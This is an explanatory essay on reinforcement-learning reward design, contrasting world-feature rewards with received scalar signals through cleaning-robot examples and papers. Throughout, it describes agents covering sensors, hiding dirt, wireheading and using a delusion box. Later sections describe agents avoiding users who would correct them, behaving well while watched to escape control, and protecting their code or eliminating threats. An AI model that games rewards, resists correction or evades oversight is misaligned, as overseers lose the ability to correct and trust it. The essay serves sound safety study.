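# Should an artificial agent's reward be defined over features of the world or over a scalar signal?

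## Reward functions, reward signals and what each can refer to

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, called a reward, that grades how well things are going. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to increase the total reward it collects. Researchers have used these methods to play Go, balance a pole on a cart and race simulated cars, and psychologists use the same mathematics to model how animals learn.

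A designer can make an agent's reward track a fact about the world, such as whether a floor is clean, or make the agent's goal the reward number itself, whatever produces it. The second design resembles the view some people hold that animals seek pleasure, and seek food only because it brings pleasure. The two designs often lead to the same behaviour, but the behaviour differs when the agent can raise the number without changing the fact.

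A cleaning robot works on a floor of ten tiles, four of them dirty, under a ceiling camera. At every step, software counts the tiles on which the camera shows no dirt, divides by ten and sends the result to the robot. The robot can clean one tile per step, or it can spend one step hanging a cloth over the lens. If it covers the lens, the software finds no dirt and sends a perfect 1, although four tiles are still dirty. The example is adapted from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, in which an imaginary office robot is rewarded for not seeing any messes, so it might close its eyes.

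### The learning loop

The standard description comes from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent receives a representation of its environment's state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. States and actions can be long lists, but the reward is always a single number. For a vat of bacteria, the state might include temperature readings and a record of the ingredients, and the action might be a target temperature and a stirring rate.

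Real agents rarely see the whole state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguishes three things: the state of the world, the observation that reaches the agent (partial and perhaps noisy), and the agent's internal state, its running summary of what it has observed. For the robot, the world includes crumbs behind the sofa, the observation is its view of the floor ahead, and the internal state might be a map. A policy is the rule that turns the internal state into an action.

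The agent's task is to make the return large, not just the next reward. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The agent therefore does better by reaching the reward sooner. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

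We can now score the robot's two plans by their discounted sum of rewards, with γ = 0.9 and the robot running indefinitely. If the robot cleans, the camera software sends 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and then 1 at every later step. If it covers the lens, the software sends 1 from the start. The last column gives the same sum computed from the share of tiles that are actually clean.

| Plan | Return from the number the robot receives | Return from the actual floor |
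|---|---|---|
| Clean the four tiles | 9.44 | 9.44 |
| Cover the lens | 10 | 6 |

So long as the robot only cleans, nobody can tell from its behaviour which column it is maximising.

An agent in the middle of a task doesn't know its return yet, so it has to estimate it. The value function V(s) is its learned estimate of the expected return from state s. A state's value can differ a lot from its reward. A robot standing under the camera with a cloth in hand gets no extra reward at that moment, but the state has a high value if the robot has learned what comes next.

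One standard way to learn these estimates is the temporal-difference update. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives it in its simplest form:

$$\delta = [r + V(s')] - V(s), \qquad V_{\text{new}}(s) = V_{\text{old}}(s) + \delta$$

Here s is the state the agent was in, s′ the state it reached, and r the reward it got on the way. The prediction error, δ, is what the agent found minus what it expected. Suppose a mouse hears a sound (s) and then finds cheese (s′) worth r = 1. The first time, the mouse expects nothing from either state, so δ = [1 + 0] − 0 = 1 and the value of the sound rises from 0 to 1. The next time, δ = [1 + 0] − 1 = 0 and nothing changes, because the sound already predicts the cheese. If the cheese then stops coming, δ is −1 and the sound's value falls back to 0. Practical versions discount V(s′) by γ and move V(s) only a fraction of the way at each update.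 With a fraction of 0.1, the sound's value would rise to 0.1, then 0.19, and gradually approach 1.

The formula includes only r, not cheese, so a device that delivered r = 1 to the mouse's learning system without any cheese would raise the value of the sound exactly as much as cheese would.

### From the designer's wish to the number that arrives

People use "reward" loosely for several stages of this process. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward the designer intended, the reward function that was implemented, and the reward the agent observes. In the robot's case, the designer wants a clean floor. The reward function takes an image and returns the share of tiles on which the software finds no dirt. The reward signal is the number, such as 0.6, that reaches the learner at a given step. When the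 robot covers the lens with a cloth, the designer's goal and the reward function stay the same, but the function is now applied to an image of the cloth.

*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) illustrates how the wish and the rule can differ even in well-defined settings. The program that mastered Go received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step, but its builders still had to pick a scoring convention that a computer could apply to a finished board. For the video game Dota, OpenAI's researchers added up many in-game signals, weighting each by how important they thought it was. When they tried rewarding only wins and penalising only losses, training was about ten times slower. A designer may therefore have good reason to write a rule that differs from the wish.

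Sources also differ on whether the reward is calculated inside or outside the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the calculation outside, even when it physically happens inside the robot's casing, because the reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. Murphy's diagram places it inside, where the agent compares its internal state with its goal. Mathewson notes that placing it outside lets researchers compare different agents on one fixed measure. The placement is a matter of convention on paper, but in a physical machine, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out, some sensor or set of transistors has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough reach could get at it. A real robot may therefore be able to change the calculation at will, despite the textbook's stipulation.

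### What the dispute is about

Every design ends in a number, whether it defines reward over features of the world or over a scalar signal. This holds whether or not the reward hypothesis is true. That hypothesis, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts among the field's dogmas, claims that all goals amount to maximising a sum of received rewards. A robot whose reward depends only on dirt still has to compare plans, and it does so by assigning 9.44 to cleaning and 6 to covering the lens.

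The essay *Utility versus Reward function* defines a reward function over histories of actions and observations, and a utility function over whole worlds. An agent never receives utility; it only acts to make some worlds more likely. If the agent knows it will take a limited number of steps, then for any utility function there is a reward function that leads to the same policies, and vice versa. Without a limit, the equivalence is only partial. For example, utility might be 1 if the agent presses button A forever and 0 if it ever presses B. The essay's method for turning utility into reward starts from a reference policy. If that policy always presses B, the method gives zero reward at every step, even though an agent that always pressed A would achieve a utility of 1. The equivalence also assumes that the agent calculates every probability perfectly.

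This doesn't settle the question, because the matching reward function has to take the whole history as input. The robot's history includes the step at which it hung the cloth, so a rule over histories could ignore every perfect reading after that, whereas the camera rule uses only the current image. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* concedes that a reward function over actions and observations equivalent to the true objective always exists, but adds that it is often far too complicated to use. People still disagree about which facts a usable number should depend on, and whether the agent should aim at the number or at what the number stands for. De Font-Reaulx traces much of the confusion to the standard algorithm, in which reward is both what the agent learns from and what it tries to maximise.

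Reward can be defined in four main ways. The goal can be the received signal itself, in which case a robot that covers the lens with a cloth and collects 1 forever has achieved its goal. The goal can be a function of world features, such as the amount of dirt on the floor, in which case covering the lens gains the robot nothing. The signal can be evidence of a latent value, an unobserved quantity that the agent tries to estimate and increase, in which case covering the lens only spoils the robot's evidence. Or the designer can compute reward from the agent's internal state, such as how far the battery is below full charge or which plan the robot is considering. If reward depends on the plan, the robot could be penalized just for considering covering the lens.

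People sometimes call a reward defined over a scalar signal "hedonic", because they compare the signal to pleasure. The comparison is disputed, since pleasure may differ from the signal that drives learning.

The answers also overlap. Everitt and colleagues discuss a proposal to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, which uses an internal state to refer to an external fact. Rewards that depend on the agent's thoughts are uncommon in practice. Steven Byrnes's essay *Reward Function Design* calls reward functions "behaviorist" if they depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world, and puts almost every reward function in the published literature in that class.

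### Names for the ways it goes wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between the reward function as written and what its designer wanted. The camera robot has this problem before it moves, because the designer wanted a clean floor and wrote a rule about images. The mismatch can be harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Skalse and colleagues, considers a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the clean rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but the written reward gives 1 for each. It misstates two of the three values but never ranks a worse result above a better one, because any two clean rooms are really worth at least 2.5 and the kitchen alone is worth 2. If the written reward instead counts only the attic, it gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although their true values are 1 and 3.5. Skalse and colleagues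 call a written reward hackable when it ranks some policy strictly higher than another that is strictly better by the true reward.

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is scoring well on a misspecified reward without doing what the designer wanted. The robot might sweep the dirt off the ten tiles and into the hallway. The signal would then rise to 1, with a clear lens and an accurate image, though the house would be as dirty as before. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk for a home robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter, which could hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

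In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated agent on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The agent could either cover dirt with a rug or carry it to a bin. It learned from a sensor's count of the cells that did not look dirty, plus a bonus for moving towards dirt or the bin. After 500 training episodes, it scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor and had delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei built the loophole in deliberately and trained on a single layout, so the run shows that ordinary training can find such a loophole, but not how common such loopholes are.

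Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward signal, or changing its inputs, such as by putting the cloth over the lens. Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering when the agent changes the relation between the facts that matter and the reward function's inputs, beyond the range the designer intended. Holding a picture in front of the camera qualifies, but sweeping dirt into the hallway doesn't, because the camera still shows the floor as it is. Osei's rug is harder to classify because it leaves the sensor alone, but it still breaks the link between the dirt and the sensor's reading, so it arguably counts as tampering under this definition.

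Wireheading is reward tampering in which the agent directly raises its own reward signal. The robot would ignore both the floor and the camera and rewrite the software so that it always sends 1. The name comes from experiments with electrodes in the brain. Usage varies, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also applies the word to an agent that interferes with the sensor counting its score.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward function is right and nobody has tampered with the signal. The agent learns a goal that matched the reward in training but differs from it in new situations. Suppose the robot trained only on pale floors with dark crumbs, and every reading was correct. It may have learned to remove dark specks. In a house with speckled tiles and spilled flour, it scrubs the pattern and leaves the flour. Byrnes attributes this to the value function, which an agent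 uses to judge plans it has not yet tried. Training brings that function closer to the true reward only in situations the agent has met. A bad result will correct the estimate afterwards, which is soon enough if the robot has only missed some flour, but too late if it has edited its reward function.

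## The case for a scalar signal the agent receives

The case for a received signal starts with the claim that a designer loses nothing by writing a goal as a stream of numbers. People who favour this approach know that an agent might tamper with the signal.

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to making the sum of "a received scalar signal" (a scalar is a single number) as large as possible on average, as quoted in Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*.

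In one sense the hypothesis can't fail. If a designer wants the agent to follow a particular policy, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that they can reward the agent with +1 whenever it takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. But a designer who can write that rule already knows what to do in every situation and hardly needs a learner. The hypothesis matters when the designer knows what result they want but not how to get it.

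The reward hypothesis concerns which goals a number can represent. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes the bolder claim that intelligence and its many abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, since an agent needs those abilities to pursue its reward well. A squirrel whose only goal is to minimise hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. A kitchen robot whose only goal is to maximise cleanliness has to tell clean forks from dirty ones, predict mess from what people say at dinner, and persuade small children to make less mess.

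Silver and colleagues draw their main evidence from the game of Go. For years researchers had worked separately on openings, shapes, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective, and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero received only the result at the end of each game, and it learned all these skills together, including openings that no human had played. The same algorithm learned a different set of skills for chess. Silver and colleagues suspect that in a rich enough world the choice of reward hardly matters. For example, an agent that got +1 for each round pebble it collected might study tides, open quarries and found a company to collect more.

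They present this as a conjecture, give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. The Go result also leaves this report's question open, because the number AlphaZero received always matched a fact about the board, and the program had no way to change how games were scored. Its success shows how much an agent can learn from a very sparse signal, but not whether such an agent would care about the win or the number if the two no longer matched.

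### Why not just describe the goal?

A designer who defines reward over world features has to specify those features in terms a machine can compute. This isn't necessary when the agent receives its reward as a number, because a person can press thumbs-up when they like what they see. Silver and colleagues point out that this covers goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, who may know every detail of the environment, and a learner, Bob, who perceives very little of it. Alice can still send Bob a number even though he lacks the concepts to understand her description of the task.

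A scalar signal can also arrive at every step, so the agent can learn from it long before the task's outcome is known. The same learning rule works whatever the number represents.

Silver and Sutton argue most strongly that an agent can go beyond its designer's ideas. An expert who grades actions before anyone has tried them can reward only what the expert already appreciates. AlphaProof, by contrast, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a proof checker that rewarded any valid proof, however strange.

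None of this implies that reward is pleasure. In a 2023 discussion that Taha reports, Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas distinguished reward from pleasure (an athlete may suffer through training for a later reward), but they disagreed about exactly how the two are related.

### Grounded rewards

Most tasks, unlike games and proofs, have no built-in score. Companies usually train language models on human judgements of an answer, which people make without waiting to see what the answer leads to. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton propose using "grounded rewards" instead, which are signals that come from the consequences. A health assistant's reward could combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. A language tutor's could be the student's exam results, and a materials scientist's could be the measured strength of a new alloy. People can supply grounded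 signals too, for example by reporting that a cake was tasty after eating it, rather than predicting that from the recipe.

Any one of these measurements would be a poor goal on its own, so Silver and Sutton add a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might compute that reward from heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user complains of exhaustion two weeks later, the complaint adjusts the network, which might then give less weight to steps and more to sleep. The assistant keeps learning from thousands of readings, even though the user has made only a handful of comments. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the grounded signals below it.

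This mixes the two designs. Heart rate and exam marks are meant to track features of the world, the user's health and command of Spanish, but the learner still receives one number from a network. Silver and Sutton also note that one can treat the user's feedback as the agent's overall reward, and everything the network computes as an internal reward that the agent constructs to increase that feedback. On that reading, the world features are only a means to the final goal, which is again a signal the agent receives.

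The second layer helps if the cleaning robot from the previous section covers the lens, because the owner still comes home to four dirty tiles and complains. The network can then learn that a reading is unreliable when it shows the floor becoming spotless in one step. This works as long as the owner sees the real floor and the robot doesn't tamper with the complaints. Grounding alone doesn't protect the measurements, because they still reach the agent as inputs, and an agent with a "delusion box" (an imaginary device for rewriting its own inputs) could set them to anything.

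Sutton and Silver both spent 2026 building companies around learning from experience. Sutton left the startup Keen Technologies in July to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. They want an agent that never stops learning and runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they called synthetic training data "a big mistake" because the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. Silver leads Ineffable Intelligence, a London company building reinforcement learning "superlearners", according to Adshead (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*. By September it was valued at $5 billion and was seeking superintelligence with the methods behind game-playing programs, as Kahn (2026) reported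 in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. So both men still back the programme, as do investors, but neither funding nor success at games can show whether a reward that users adjust will keep tracking what they want.

### Which goals fit into a sum

The reward hypothesis can be tested mathematically once "goal" has a precise definition. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) define a goal as a ranking of possible histories of observations and actions. Because the world involves chance, the goal must also rank gambles, such as a 30% chance of one history and a 70% chance of another. They prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. They also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

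The table gives the conditions in plain terms, with examples, several of them new. A, B and C stand for histories or gambles over histories.

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options are either equally good or one is better | Justice and mercy both matter, and nobody can compare them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Tea over coffee, coffee over juice, juice over tea |
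| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C never changes their order | Clean as many rooms as possible, with at most one scratch a day on average |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | No amount of cleaning justifies any risk of injury |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two futures scales the gap between them by a factor that depends only on that step | Use a different tool in each room |

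The scratch rule can reverse its ranking of two plans when both are mixed with the same chance of staying idle. Suppose a careful plan cleans four rooms with no scratches, and a fast plan cleans ten rooms with two scratches. The careful plan ranks higher because the fast one breaks the limit. Now suppose the robot flips a fair coin before either plan and stays idle on tails. The careful plan then averages two rooms and no scratches, while the fast plan averages five rooms and one scratch. The limit allows one scratch, so the fast plan now ranks higher. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this type to show why goals with constraints on averages don't always reduce to one reward.

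Continuity fails when safety has absolute priority over cleanliness. Let A be a clean floor with nobody hurt, B a dirty floor with nobody hurt, and C an injury. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. But any gamble with a chance of C, however small, is worse than B, and a gamble with no chance of C is A, which is better than B. A reward function can only approximate such a goal, by giving injury a very large penalty.

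The first four conditions are the classical ones that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for rational choice. They guarantee a utility u for every history, and from u one can always construct a reward: pay the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step raised u. The catch is that whoever computes this reward may have to remember the entire history. The fifth condition removes the need for memory. With it, the utility of a history that begins with step t and continues with h takes the form

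$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

so the reward r depends only on the latest observation and action. Researchers call such a reward Markov. The discount γ may vary from step to step, which makes the theorem more generous than the usual setup with one fixed discount. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* arrives at a similar need. For some rational preferences the agent must receive a multiplier as well as a reward, and adding up rewards suffices only under a further condition.

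Abel and colleagues found simple tasks for which no Markov reward works. One is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. Another has just two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. For example, a robot alternates forever between the kitchen and the hall, and can mop or vacuum in each. Its owner wants one room mopped and the other vacuumed, and doesn't mind which is which.

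Let k_m and k_v be the rewards for mopping and vacuuming the kitchen, and h_m and h_v the same for the hall. For one round, ignoring discounting for a moment, the four policies earn:

| Kitchen | Hall | Reward per round | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mop | Vacuum | k_m + h_v | Yes |
| Vacuum | Mop | k_v + h_m | Yes |
| Mop | Mop | k_m + h_m | No |
| Vacuum | Vacuum | k_v + h_v | No |

The rewards in the two acceptable rows add up to k_m + k_v + h_m + h_v, and so do those in the two unacceptable rows. The acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the designer picks. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies both hall rewards by the same factor.

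The designer can solve this problem by giving the robot memory. If its state includes the tool it used in the previous room, the designer can reward it with +1 for switching tools. Memory can also solve the problem when the goal includes a dislike of risk. Suppose the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, with equal probability, and then picks a second reward of 0 or 1. Always picking 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Picking the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the goal subtracts three points per unit of variance, the second plan scores 1 and the first scores 0.75, but the agent can follow the second plan only if it remembers the first reward.

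Abel and colleagues tested how often Markov rewards can express a task by generating random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checking 200 tasks for each setting. In nearly all settings, Markov rewards could express some of the tasks but not all, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment. Finally, they prove that a task can have a good reward in each of two environments without any single reward that works in both, which is a problem for anyone designing a home robot for houses they haven't seen.

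Some of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples are tasks that specify what the agent should do in a state it never reaches, and no reward can express that preference. Bowling and colleagues reject these counterexamples because, if goals are about what happens, two policies that always produce the same history are equally good, and there is no preference for a reward to express.

These results bear less on the choice between signal and world features than they may seem to. The mop-and-vacuum problem arises because the reward can't depend on what happened a step earlier, so a rule that reads the true state of the current room directly, without a camera, fails in the same way. If anything, memory gives the received signal a small advantage. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to a designer who observes more than the agent and sends it the reward. Such a designer can remember the previous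 room for the robot, though the robot may still need its own memory to act well.

### One number or several

Memory does not help with goals that violate completeness or continuity, so these goals are an objection to using a single number at all. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject goals whose parts are incomparable or have no common measure. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) go further in *Scalar reward is not enough* and recommend that agents receive a vector of separate rewards for, say, cleanliness, quiet and safety.

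Silver and colleagues had already answered that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose one plan scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. An owner may well prefer the third. But if the weights add up to 1, the third plan always scores 4 and one of the other two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third.

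This rules out weighted sums, but not scalars in general. The designer could reward the agent at the end of the day with the lower of the two scores, which gives the compromise 4 and each extreme 0. That reward is still one number, though it comes late and somebody has to track both scores until then. No single number can exactly express an absolute priority, such as safety before everything else. Bowling and colleagues agree that vectors can express more than scalars, but add that the extra goals all violate at least one of their conditions. The disagreement is therefore about those conditions. You lose nothing with a scalar if you think a sensible goal must give a small risk of injury some finite weight, but you do lose something if you think some things should never be traded off against others.

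Vamplew and colleagues also make practical arguments, which seem stronger to me than the mathematical one because they hold even if a perfect scalar exists. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt at once when its owner's priorities change, while an agent that has only seen the total must learn again. The first agent can explain which trade-off it made, and it can notice a trade-off it has never faced, such as a parrot loose in an automated factory, and hand the decision to a person. Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology, but whether brains use one common scale of value is contested. An agent with separate objectives must still choose in the end, and a bad rule for combining them can do as much harm as a bad scalar.

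Vamplew and colleagues were also alarmed by the pebble collector, which Silver and colleagues had presented as an encouraging example. They compared it to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that consumes the world's resources because it was told to make paperclips.

### Does user feedback make the signal safe?

Silver and Sutton reply to the paperclip story that, with an adjustable reward, signs of human concern would change the reward function before the factory had used up the Earth. People similarly give each other targets and revise them after someone games the system. Silver and Sutton concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

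Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motives, objected in 2025 that this leaves the central problem unsolved. He agrees with much of the forecast and expects powerful agents that learn mainly from experience. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a user's fitness readings does best by forcing the user to exercise and making sure nobody can stop it. Maximising other measurements leads to similar problems. Using user feedback to set the weights on a hundred such measurements does not help if every possible weighting leads a powerful agent to do something terrible.

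Byrnes argues that correcting the reward over time also fails. At present, a developer who sees an agent misbehave edits the reward and retrains the agent, and this works well. But an agent that is good at planning will treat a coming edit as an obstacle to its current aims. It could behave well while people are watching and prepare to escape their control. Each earlier success of editing and retraining would make the developer more confident in the method, until it failed. Byrnes adds that the good behavior of language models offers little reassurance, because they learned it largely by imitating people, and an agent that learns from reward alone would not learn it that way.

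One answer is that companies will have to learn to stop reward hacking before they can reach extreme capabilities, because an agent that cheats on its tasks is a bad product. This is plausible for cheating that customers notice, but it doesn't address the case Byrnes worries about, in which the agent can hide what it is doing. Another answer is to reward only short-term results, so that the agent has no reason to plan a takeover. Byrnes grants that this might help, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton count among the main attractions of their agents.

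Byrnes's argument also has a gap, since the claim that every weighting is dangerous rests on examples and nobody has proved it. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, because some very capable people are also kind, and expects it to look more like human social instincts than a set of health and sales figures. Still, I think the burden of proof falls on Silver and Sutton. Their remedy depends on people noticing a problem and the agent accepting the correction, but they don't explain why an agent that maximises its current reward would accept it.

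## The case for reward defined over features of the world

An agent that maximises a number it receives has a reason to interfere with whatever produces that number. Silver and Sutton rely on users to notice the interference and correct it. Proponents of defining reward over features of the world want an agent that gains nothing by interfering.

Much of the argument for defining reward over features of the world dates from 2011, when Ring and Orseau asked in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* what different kinds of agent would do if they could rewrite their own observations.

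### The delusion box

The delusion box sits between the world and the agent. At every step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program, d, for the box to run. The world produces an observation, the box applies d to it, and the agent sees only the result:

$$o_t = d_t(o^{\text{world}}_t)$$

At the start, d changes nothing. The agents are idealised planners with unlimited computing power. They differ in what earns them utility and in how they weigh the future.

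| Agent | What earns it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives, between 0 and 1 | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet the goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
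| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible worlds it might be in | Does not use the box consistently |

Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent assigns probability p to having a working box and expects an average reward of r̄ without using one. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), a bound that assumes perfect reward in every world without a working box. Using the box is therefore worth more whenever p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). For example, an agent that expects an average reward of 0.6 per step without the box will use it by the time it is about 71% sure that it has a working one.

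The goal-seeking agent is a problem for the view that replacing the reward with a goal is enough to prevent tampering. Its goal is a condition on what it observes, and faking the right observations usually takes fewer steps than changing the world to produce them. Faking them also deprives the agent of accurate information about the world, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite its reward and leave its other observations intact.

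Ring and Orseau argue that only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designer intended, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. Their argument is for a version that already knows how its environment works, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly. They call their results "statements" backed by "arguments", since not all of them have rigorous proofs. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. Such an agent is little help with a task like cleaning a floor, though, because it cares about the dirt only as something to study.

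An agent with a delusion box may still do harm. Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code, which gives the agent a reason to protect it. In a simplified case, the best plan for the reinforcement-learning agent becomes identical to that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged, because the box supplies perfect reward for as long as the agent survives. The goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use the box, and it could make a place safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

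### Scoring a model of the world

Daniel Dewey proposed in the same year that agents should have no reward channel. His agent, called an observation-utility agent, has a utility function over histories of actions and observations. It predicts the history that each plan would produce, scores it, and picks the plan with the highest expected score. Unlike Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, it can take its own actions into account, so its utility function could give no credit for a spotless image that appears after the agent hangs a cloth, provided the designer anticipates that trick.

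In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch gives the example of an agent that a man called Bob rewards by pressing a button. A clever enough agent can threaten Bob, deceive him or find someone else to press the button. A utility function could instead refer to the things Bob cares about. Heinisch considers this strictly harder than supplying rewards, because the designer has to describe those things in advance. He also considers it strictly safer, because a utility function can copy any reward scheme by adding up the rewards. The second claim is too strong, because although the best utility function must be at least as good as the best reward scheme, the one a designer writes may be worse.

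In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proposes a two-step method that makes it unnecessary to list every trick. First, the agent uses its observations and actions to learn a model of its environment. The cleaning robot's model might include ten tiles, a camera and a cloth, and how they affect one another. Second, the utility function scores the states of objects in that model, for example by the share of tiles that are clean. The robot uses its observations as evidence about the tiles, but the score depends only on the tiles.

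The two designs give different results on a busier floor than the one described earlier. Suppose each step of work leaves six of the ten tiles clean, and people then dirty all ten again. The camera outputs 0.6 for every step the robot spends cleaning, but 1 if the robot covers the lens. With γ = 0.9, a reward of r at every step adds up to r/(1 − 0.9), or 10r.

| Plan | Total signal | Total predicted cleanliness |
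|---|---|---|
| Clean at every step | 6 | 6 |
| Cover the lens and stop cleaning | 10 | 0 |
| Cover the lens, then clean | 10 | 5.4 |

A robot that maximises the signal covers the lens, and after that its reward is the same whether or not it cleans. A robot that scores predicted cleanliness keeps cleaning. As the last row shows, covering the lens lowers its score only by using up one step, which leaves 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

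In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) draws an analogy to his own motives. He predicts from his model of the world that becoming a methamphetamine addict would make him stop valuing his health and his wife. He values both now, so he judges addiction a bad outcome, however much his future self might enjoy the drug.

The idea soon spread among people writing about advanced AI. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, for instance, sets reinforcement learners aside and assumes a future AI whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs. It adds that a reward maximiser might never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect its hardware. This is hard to reconcile with Ring and Orseau's result, in which a reward maximiser that understands its situation protects itself above all else.

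### Rewriting the rule and fooling its inputs

One reader of Heinisch's essay objected that the machine has to compute the measure somewhere, whether you call it a reward or a utility, so a machine built to maximise it will end up changing the computation. Protecting the computation would help for a while, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences, so they would rather remove its motive to tamper.

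Their method, current-reward-function optimisation, goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Let θ_t stand for the settings of the reward function at step t. An ordinary agent planning at step k tries to maximise the first of these sums, and a current-reward-function agent the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\theta_k)$$

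S_t is the state of the world at step t. The only change is that θ_k replaces θ_t, so the agent judges every future by the function it has now. Suppose the robot considers rewriting its software to send 1 forever and then switching off its brushes. The rewritten function would give that future a total of 10, but the present function would give it 0 because the floor would be dirty. The reader's objection fails against this design because the agent ignores how high the number in the register will be tomorrow when it compares plans today.

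Designers make mistakes, though, and need to be able to change the reward function themselves. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid world in which an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area. The initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also flip the function's settings by stepping on special tiles.

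An ordinary reinforcement learner changes its reward settings so that rocks and diamonds are both rewarded, then collects both. A current-reward-function agent evaluates plans using the reward function it has now. If it foresees that a correction would change its behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The designer can instead have the agent plan as if its reward function will never change. That agent has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

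This partly answers the question Silver and Sutton left open, of why an agent would accept a correction. The agent accepts it because it ignores the correction when planning. But this makes its plans worse, as another reader of Heinisch's essay showed with a game. An agent chooses A or B twice. Its original function gives 10 for AA, −1 for AB, 0 for BA and 1 for BB, but before the second choice a program will swap the scores for AA and AB. An agent that ignores the swap chooses A first, expecting 10. After the swap it prefers B, so it ends up with AB, which its original function scored at −1. An agent that foresees the swap chooses B both times and gets 1.

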